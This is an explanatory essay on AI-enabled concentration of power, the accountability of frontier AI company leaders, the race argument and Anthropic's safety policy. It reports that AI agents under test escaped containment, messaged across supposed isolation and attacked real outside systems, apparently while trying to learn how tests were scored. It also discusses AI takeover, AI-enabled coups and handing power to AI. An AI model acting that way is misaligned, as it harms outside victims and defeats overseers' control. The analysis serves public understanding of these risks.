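# Concentration of power through advanced AI and the accountability of its developers

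## The companies, the people who run them and the power in question

Concentration of power through advanced AI is the prospect that a small group of people will gain large and unchecked power over everyone else by controlling the most capable AI systems. The worry centres on the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few such companies, largely because of cost. xAI spent an estimated $480 million to train one model, Grok 4, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

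Five American-owned companies lead the field in late 2026, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are trying to catch up. The release dates in the table come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Who runs it | Leading models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | Private |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Listed on the Nasdaq since November |
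| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Muse series | Listed |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Grok series | Merged with SpaceX, listed since June |

Amodei and his co-founders once worked at OpenAI. They started Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI, under Altman, would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's public offering valued it at around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI raised money in the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

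Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154 on it. A year later, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at about 174, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion.

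Despite this growth, no developer has a long lead. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Some developers release models with open weights, meaning that they publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best of these trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by only six or seven months. Fears of extreme concentration of power are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. The leading models cannot yet replace staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six of them real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

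### Superintelligence and what it would change

Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Business Today, in a guide to the debate of September 2026, notes that no such system exists. The words "nearly all" matter because current models are much better at some tasks than others. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in the same season that Hong's six models fell short as office workers.

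Superintelligence would affect power by reducing the number of people a leader needs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. The leader of an undertaking that large has to persuade workers that it is good, or at least tolerable, because they can leave if it is not. A leader with millions of AI workers would not face that check. 80,000 Hours adds that the benefit would go disproportionately to whoever has the best systems, since developers already use some models they do not release.

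Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which may accelerate progress. If one developer's models learned to do AI research as well as its human staff, it could run many copies at once to produce a better model, which would then complete the next round faster. Rivals who started some months later might never catch up, but only if they were already far behind or the leader's first gain was very large. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the process might stall and let rivals catch up. It cites a survey of researchers who had published in top AI journals, in which the median respondent saw a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Researchers therefore tend to consider such progress unlikely but not negligibly so, and much of the case for a single dominant company depends on it.

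Concentration of power comes in degrees. 80,000 Hours is most concerned with the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. No country has more than a quarter of world output, and no company has as much as 1 per cent. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion against world output of $110 trillion, or about 0.6 per cent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, or 0.06 per cent of world output. Even that overstates Anthropic's share, because revenue includes what it pays to suppliers. An argument that frontier developers will dominate therefore has to rest on their growth and on what their systems could do, rather than on their present size.

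### Three kinds of power

Economic power is control over money, work and goods. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, goes to paying people for their labour, and AI that did the same work more cheaply would shift part of that money to its owners. If the firms of one country replaced their accountants with a single company's AI, that company would collect fees for work that thousands of people had been paid to do. It would also pay much of the tax those people used to pay, which would give the government a reason to accommodate the company's interests.

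Political and military power is the ability to make binding rules and back them with force. A defence ministry might field armed drones whose makers had trained them to obey one official personally, regardless of the law. That official would then command a force in which nobody could refuse an unlawful order.

AI companies also have power over what people know. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and they make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. If the maker of a chatbot with that reach wanted to buy a rival, and the chatbot's answers about the merger slightly favoured the maker, many voters would get the maker's case from what they took to be a neutral adviser. Careless training could produce the same bias even if the maker didn't intend it.

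Holding one kind of power makes it easier to get the others. Wealth buys political influence, and a public that cannot tell what is going on is slow to resist either economic or political power. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which kind matters most. The organization worries mainly about the combination, and it acknowledges that power over knowledge is the least studied of the three.

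### AI takeover and human power grabs

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for their own ends, while in a human power grab, people use AI to seize power. The most drastic form of power grab is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately takes over a state, relying on AI instead of the human supporters that earlier plotters needed.

The difference matters for the choice of safeguards. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would never stage a takeover, but it would be the ideal tool for an owner who wanted a coup. Doubts about whether AI systems are obedient give some protection against their owners, because plotters who suspect that their AI might turn on them have a reason to hold back.

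Writers still tend to treat the two dangers together, on reasonable grounds. The capabilities are largely the same, since a system able to outmanoeuvre a government could do so for itself or on someone's orders. In some cases, people and AI systems both gain power at everyone else's expense. The remedies also overlap. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose, and auditors look for one with much the same methods they use to look for aims the system acquired by accident.

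A developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, which lowers the risk of AI takeover, but it would also concentrate power in the way that makes people worry about power grabs. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether concentration makes the other risks from AI better or worse on balance.

Power could also pass to AI systems without anybody seizing it. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes a dispute from late November 2026 over "handoverism", the idea of deliberately giving the future over to AI. Many people in the field say they oppose it. He replies that there will be strong pressure towards a handover once superintelligence exists, and that opposing a handover is not a plan for avoiding one.

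### A test of accountability

People are accountable when they have to explain their decisions to others who can punish, overrule or remove them. Accountability has three parts, the duty to explain, the risk of punishment and the risk of removal, and a person can face one without the other two.

The chief executive of a large bank faces all of them. In 2016 American regulators announced that Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened around two million accounts that customers may never have authorised. John Stumpf, the chief executive, had to explain himself to committees of both houses of Congress, and because the regulators had already published their findings, he could not choose which facts to discuss. As punishment, the bank's board stripped him of $41 million in stock awards, and in 2020 he accepted a $17.5 million fine from the Office of the Comptroller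 of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The board could also dismiss him, and he resigned within weeks of the hearings. The regulator later barred him from banking for life.

Applying the same test to anyone else means finding out who can demand an explanation and check it, who can impose a penalty that hurts, and who can remove the person from office without their consent. Overruling is a weaker form of removal, in which the person has one decision reversed but keeps the job. Who can remove the head of an AI company depends on who holds the votes, which differs from company to company.

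Accountability of this kind mostly works after the event. Stumpf's fine came more than three years after the hearings, but the delay did little harm to the process because Congress, the regulators and the board kept their powers throughout. Extreme concentration of power might not leave such institutions in place, and punishment might then never come. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did most of the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would lose their force, and a regime run by AI could outlast the people who set it up.

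### Where the positions part

Critics of AI companies say the people who run them are seeking power that nobody can safely hold. Business Today reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accuses the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His complaint is mainly about safety. 80,000 Hours gives more of the argument about power, which it directs at governments as well as companies.

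The developers answer that they can build such systems responsibly. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to keep its systems safe and under human control, and Altman and Musk have both endorsed his call for a slower pace. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. That promise is less reassuring when the pressure comes from an elected legislature than when it comes from a reckless politician.

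A third group sees the greater danger in states, which already have armies and police. Amodei shares some of this fear. He refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A fourth group, which includes the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, worries more about ordinary corporate power, such as market dominance, lobbying and control over workers, none of which requires superintelligence. The Trump administration rejects a slowdown because, Trump says, "whoever wins AI wins".

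These camps disagree over whether control of advanced AI could become control of a country, and much of the critics' case depends on the answer. They also disagree over whether a company's own structure can restrain its leader. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It is unclear how much this requirement constrains anyone.

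Another dispute is whether a public can consent to superintelligence or refuse it. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so the relevant public is far larger than the electorate that voted in the American midterms of November 2026. The remaining disagreement is about which legal and political means outsiders have to change what a developer does, whether federal law should override state law on the subject (preemption), and how long any of those means would work on a company whose systems had become more capable than the officials overseeing it.

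## The case that leaders of AI companies seek power they cannot safely hold

Critics rarely set out the whole argument against the leaders of AI companies, but most versions of it follow the same steps:

1. The leaders of frontier developers are seeking control of superintelligence.
2. Whoever controls superintelligence gains vast power over everyone else.
3. These leaders cannot safely hold that power.
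4. Governments should therefore not let them build it.

The developers largely agree that superintelligence would bring great power. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, cites Amodei's description of advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei thought a competent security official would tell a head of state that such a country was the gravest threat in a century, if not ever.

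The dispute is therefore about the leaders' motives and their fitness to hold the power. Someone who agreed with the critics on both could still reject their conclusion by arguing that somebody worse would build superintelligence first. Altman made that argument in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

### Two meanings of "cannot safely hold"

Some critics, including several who work at AI companies, argue that the companies cannot safely hold the power they seek because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. One Anthropic employee wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction,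 perhaps within a few years, and that senior staff tend to be the most worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both remarks.

Other critics object to anyone having so much power, even over an AI that obeyed every order. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether readers would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. He wants outsiders to review such decisions. Lovely complains that Amodei, perhaps more than anyone else, has decided on everybody's behalf that the technology should exist. Lovely also accuses Amodei of gambling with people's lives, so he holds both views, but most of his argument is about who gets to choose.

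The two complaints call for different remedies. Making AI reliably obedient would address only the first. A review board like the one Marcus wants could forbid the release of an uncontrollable system, but it could not make that system safe.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

The most direct evidence about motive dates from 2015. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' private emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, puts them in order. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he sent Musk a proposal, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Under the proposal, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear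 what that required, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman.

The two men were evidently comfortable with five people deciding for everyone else. The emails are weaker evidence that either wanted power for himself. Both saw their project as a defence against somebody else's. Altman also wrote that the AI should empower individuals, and promised to support regulation. Musk argued in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI, and complained of what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

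By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars, and therefore a for-profit company, and they fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the correspondence while he was suing it. He wrote in one email that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he sketched a board of twelve to sixteen people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

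On 20 September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" about control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. He had said he didn't want that, but they doubted he would give up control when the time came, because he insisted on being chief executive while claiming to hate the job. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual. All three feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, so Sutskever and Brockman saw no sense in a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

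They had doubts about Altman too. They asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motive, and how it connected to his political goals. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about keeping OpenAI a non-profit.

Sutskever and Brockman had worked closely with both men and wrote that they had kept quiet until then for fear of losing them as partners, so the warning probably reflects what they believed. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but the questions about Altman do not flatter its own chief executive. The email is still a prediction, because Musk never got the control he was bargaining for and nobody found out whether he would have given it up.

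Altman testified in court on 12 May 2026 that his co-founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died. According to Altman, Musk answered that he hadn't thought about it much, but that maybe he should pass it to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also reports Altman's claim that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract saying so.

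Altman was recalling, almost nine years later, an offhand remark by Musk, who was suing him. The 2017 email supports his broader claim that Musk was holding out for control, but it does not mention children. Musk's lawyer began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Even if Altman quoted Musk correctly, the remark suggests carelessness more than a plan by Musk to pass control to his children. Carelessness is still a serious fault in someone negotiating for control of a technology he considered dangerous.

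### The *New Yorker* investigation of Altman

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had spent more than a year on it, talked to over a hundred people and interviewed Altman repeatedly. They also had documents, which Tech Brew says included secret memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made while he worked at OpenAI.

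Farrow and Marantz describe many occasions, large and small, on which colleagues say Altman misled them, but found no single decisive act. People allege that he hid some of his financial interests and deceived board members and executives about the safety testing that some products required. They also allege that OpenAI's leaders considered playing the United States, China and Russia against each other to sell AGI to the highest bidder, and that some staff threatened to resign over it. OpenAI says this was one of many ideas and that nothing came of it. In a more trivial case, colleagues remember Altman claiming to be a table tennis champion and then turning out to be one of the worst players in the office. Altman says he was probably joking.

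The reporters also spent months investigating lurid claims about his private life, found no evidence for them and concluded that his rivals were pushing them.

Altman answered in a blog post, which ZDNet Korea's *자택 공격 당한 샘 알트먼, 무슨 말 했나* summarises. He admitted many mistakes, said that his habit of avoiding conflict had caused trouble for himself and the company, and apologised to people he had hurt. He also wrote that the industry has a "ring of power" dynamic, in which people become fixated on controlling AGI and behave abnormally as it comes closer. Critics make much the same argument, although Altman was describing the whole industry.

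The investigation deals more with whether people can believe Altman than with whether he wants to rule. Some interviewees called him hungry for power, but Farrow thinks he tends to tell people what they want to hear and doubts that he is as Machiavellian as his harshest critics claim. Some of the evidence comes from Sutskever and Amodei, who both left OpenAI to found rival companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, judged the article mostly fair but thought it framed some incidents to look suspicious. He also notes that Paul Graham disputes its account of how Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

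Honesty still matters to the argument about power, because accountability begins with a duty to explain, and a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's word doesn't know what it is supervising. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, discussed the legal questions that the article raises, including possible fraud and risks to national security, and ended by asking whether any of them was enough to change OpenAI's course.

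### The "god in a box" slide

Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting to put AI itself in charge. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in reporting on 25 November that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an internal slide from several years ago, disclosed in litigation, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

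Lovely gives a fuller version of the slide and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. In Lovely's version, Kaplan asked what the company's vision was for a better world over 5, 10 or 15 years, with the phrase in brackets in the middle of the question. Kaplan might have meant the phrase as a goal, as shorthand for an idea under discussion or as a joke. Lovely publicly asked Amodei whether he and Kaplan disavowed it, but had received no answer when he published.

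Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei told the *New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where a machine would make better decisions.

Amodei called the report absurd. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that for thousands of years advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions. He argued that people should refuse autocracy because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency, and that they should refuse government by AI for the same reason. He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing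 a drug, and said he had mixed feelings about the latter. He also pointed out that he had warned in print against AI companies usurping power.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* notes that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks, although he did answer one about autonomous weapons. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, thinks the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two questions. A system that makes every safety-critical decision in hospitals and on roads does much of what governments do.

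The episode is weak evidence that Amodei wants power for himself. The evidence comes from anonymous accounts of what his employees think, and the executives who publicly criticised the idea of a handover, including Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, work for his competitors. People can also expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that this expectation is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of the people who hold it think a handover would be good.

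A developer who handed decisions to an AI would first have shaped its values, and Lovely's objection applies to that stage. He accepts that individuals may choose to leave particular decisions to machines, but objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone.

### Agents that reached outside systems

More recent evidence supports the fear that developers cannot control their AI. On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another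 had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, and hours later it paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

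These were mostly failures of containment. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the companies had asked the agents to practise hacking, and the agents went on to attack real targets. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face case were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which is a much smaller aim than seizing power. The companies stopped the agents and published what they found. But OpenAI took a week to trace a break-in to its own agents, and by then the victim had already announced it. A more capable system could do far more damage in a week. The public depends heavily on the companies' own reports, so it cannot tell how many smaller incidents there have been.

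Anthropic is handing more of its own development to Claude. It told investors that each new version of Claude speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Amodei says he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he has not said how much supervision would be enough.

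Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic over this danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he announced his departure on 8 September, and Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) covered his warning the next day. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. He therefore gave up money two months before Anthropic went public, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not evidence of what Amodei or Altman want.

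Others share his fear and have kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing ahead at all costs absurd. Both companies were still racing. People may build a technology they believe could kill them if they expect others to build it anyway, so their fear doesn't show that they seek power.

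### Whether uncontrollable AI gives anyone power

A critic who accuses Altman of building a machine that nobody can control, and also of planning to rule through it, seems to owe an explanation. If nobody can control superintelligence, its makers gain no power from it and would be victims along with everyone else. As Brockman wrote to Musk in 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." A leader who understood this would have no selfish reason to build superintelligence.

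One explanation is that people often seek power they would fail to keep. A leader might overestimate his engineers, or decide that a fair chance of controlling the system was worth the risk to everyone else. Control can also be partial. OpenAI's revenue was growing fast in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer can profit from systems it controls only most of the time. A leader could also gain real power from an AI that stopped obeying him after several years.

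A critic can also object without knowing whether superintelligence will be obedient. If it is, a few people will have vast power, and if it isn't, nobody will be in charge. The claim about obedient AI is the weaker half of this argument. A leader with an obedient AI who remained subject to courts and elections would be rich and influential, but not necessarily a tyrant, so the critic has to argue that courts and elections would fail.

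An attempted power grab could also make both dangers worse. A leader who wanted a decisive lead would have reason to cut testing short, keep his strongest models secret and get rid of staff likely to object. To use AI against a government, he would have to give the AI access to weapons or sensitive networks and train it to take part in illegal acts it would otherwise refuse. These steps would remove obstacles to an AI system pursuing its own goals. Even if he failed to seize the state, the AI might still have the access and training he had given it.

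Nobody has tried to seize power with advanced AI, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives. People plotting to do so might hold back if they distrusted their own AI, but only if they feared it more than they feared a rival. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and a founder in that state could easily decide that losing the race was the greater risk.

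### Bad character or a position without checks

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they very much wanted to work with him, but they objected to a structure that would have let him become a dictator if he chose to. They would have objected to anyone else in his place. Amodei has expressed a similar worry about his own industry. He is "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people are making decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

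If the problem is the position itself, critics don't need to prove anything about a leader's motives. Replacing Altman with someone more honest would not help much, because the successor would have the same power and could change once in office.

This version of the argument, however, gives no reason to stop a leader whom outsiders could really overrule and dismiss. It therefore supports a ban on building superintelligence without such checks, rather than a ban on building it at all. It also applies to presidents and generals. When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government, he answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He suggested some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he thought would take years to arrange.

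Lovely finds this inadequate because Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, well before any such oversight exists. He compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. The comparison overstates what Anthropic has today, since it sells its models to the public and rivals have models that are nearly as good. The comparison would be fairer if one company pulled far ahead.

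Until outside checks exist, the leaders' characters matter because the leaders themselves decide how much supervision to accept. According to Altman, Musk would not put a limit on his own control in writing. Former OpenAI directors testified that they dismissed Altman in 2023 partly because he resisted the board's oversight. He returned within five days. For people whose main fear is losing control of the AI, even a scrupulous, well-supervised leader would not be enough, because he would know no better than anyone else how to control it.

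## The developers' case for building it themselves, and the promises they make

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say that it would be dangerous for a single company to control AI. They are building it anyway because they expect others to do so regardless, and they would rather careful people lead than careless ones. Amodei (2026) gave the best-known version of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and published a sequel on 30 November.

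### The case for a careful company at the front

Amodei was a biologist before he moved to AI in 2014, because he thought it would become the fastest route to new medical treatments. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He therefore sees delay as harmful, and thinks a company that refused to build AI would either deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states.

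Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed and depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He argues that if many companies can build powerful AI, a careful one can reduce the total risk by getting the others to copy its practices, a process he calls the "race to the top".

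Anthropic influences other companies partly through hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The leading company has the most influence of this kind, which is a reason for wanting to lead, although he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

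Events in September 2026 lend this some support. On 12 September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI, though no law required it. But the programme OpenAI announced two months later was much narrower than Altman had promised.

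Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that other companies copy it in both races. He thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but thinks the effect would be weaker.

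Another reason for companies to set standards is that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislation catches up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

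Altman puts more weight on freedom. In a podcast interview that News Anyway reported in 2026, he said the current fight was over whether the world was heading for "AI authoritarianism or liberty". He thought it would be "very, very bad" for one company or government to control AI, and he wants to give people the technology and let them use it as they want. OpenAI signed an industry letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic neither signed nor supported the letter. But OpenAI keeps its own leading models closed, so people can use them only on its terms.

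Amodei would accept limited outside control. In the CBS interview he first offered to give up the technology to "the right combination of governments", but when the interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, pressed him, he said he didn't know about handing it over and spoke only of joint oversight. Obsolete concludes that Amodei would never accept being fully subordinate to any government or group of governments. The interview gives this reading some support, since Kent had asked about the government and Amodei answered with a joint body that does not exist yet.

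### The race argument in numbers

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the race argument depends on. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent if a careful company's rivals lead and 15 per cent if the careful company leads. Suppose also that entering the race gives it a one-in-three chance of leading. If it stays out, the risk is 25 per cent. If it enters, the risk is

(1/3 × 15%) + (2/3 × 25%) ≈ 21.7%

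Entering therefore reduces the risk by about 3.3 percentage points, as long as it changes nothing else. But another competitor may push every company to move faster and test less. If this raises the risk by more than about 3.3 points, the careful company does harm by entering. An increase of four points, for example, would bring the total to 25.7 per cent, higher than if the company had stayed out.

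The break-even figure is the chance of leading multiplied by the difference in risk between the careful company and its rivals. A company that overestimates how careful it is will therefore overestimate its benefit. If the true risk under its leadership were 22 per cent instead of 15, one extra percentage point of risk from competition would cancel the benefit.

The chance of leading is the best supported of these numbers. One in three is a reasonable guess for Anthropic today, since its best public model is tied with OpenAI's on Epoch's index and Google is also releasing frontier models quickly. It would have been a much bolder guess when Anthropic started in 2021.

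The 25 and 15 per cent figures are judgements, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there is no accident record. The developers' behaviour so far is only a rough guide to the difference between them. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems this year, although Amodei says the incidents at other companies, including his own, were less severe than the attack on Hugging Face.

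Amodei himself says that a leading company speeds up the field and that commercial pressure can make the risks worse. His admissions settle the direction of competition's effect, but not its size.

Each new entrant can make the same calculation. Altman reasoned this way about Google in 2015, and Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would be careful enough. A series of companies could together raise the risk that each believed it was lowering.

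The calculation also counts only catastrophes. Even if the careful company won and no catastrophe followed, its leaders would still have power that nobody could check, which is what the critics object to.

### Whether to stop alone

A company already in the AI race has done much of the harm of entering it, so the question now is whether to leave. In November 2026, people concerned with AI safety argued about a proposal called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), under which employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and warn governments and the press.

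According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander still supports a global pause but objects to campaigning mainly or only for companies to stop on their own. He wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies go as fast as they can, reach dangerous AI first, and use their lead to make it safer before they release it. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answers that people who openly want to win the race would do the same, and that both groups believe they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate.

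Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states such as China must not build AI first.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its research on making models more capable, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. It would risk some of its lead for a chance that others would stop too. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

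Amodei has promised that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe it cannot build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it can't.

### Safety policies and the dropped pledge

The race argument works only for a company that is more careful than its rivals. Amodei accepts that outsiders should want more than his word that his company is, and wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A promise's value to outsiders depends on who can change it and who would know if the company broke it.

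Anthropic's main written promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and reports that quantify the risks from its models.

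The change follows from the race argument, since a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to someone else. But it removes the duty to pause in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The policy apparently would not have required a pause in November 2026, when Anthropic was level with OpenAI, though Anthropic chose to delay its next model anyway.

Anthropic wrote the policy and was free to rewrite it. It did so openly, and the press reported the change at once. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether the company follows the policy from day to day. Mowshowitz worries that a determined company could game risk reports. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy SB 53, a California law, and kept its own policy alongside it.

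### Evaluators inside the companies

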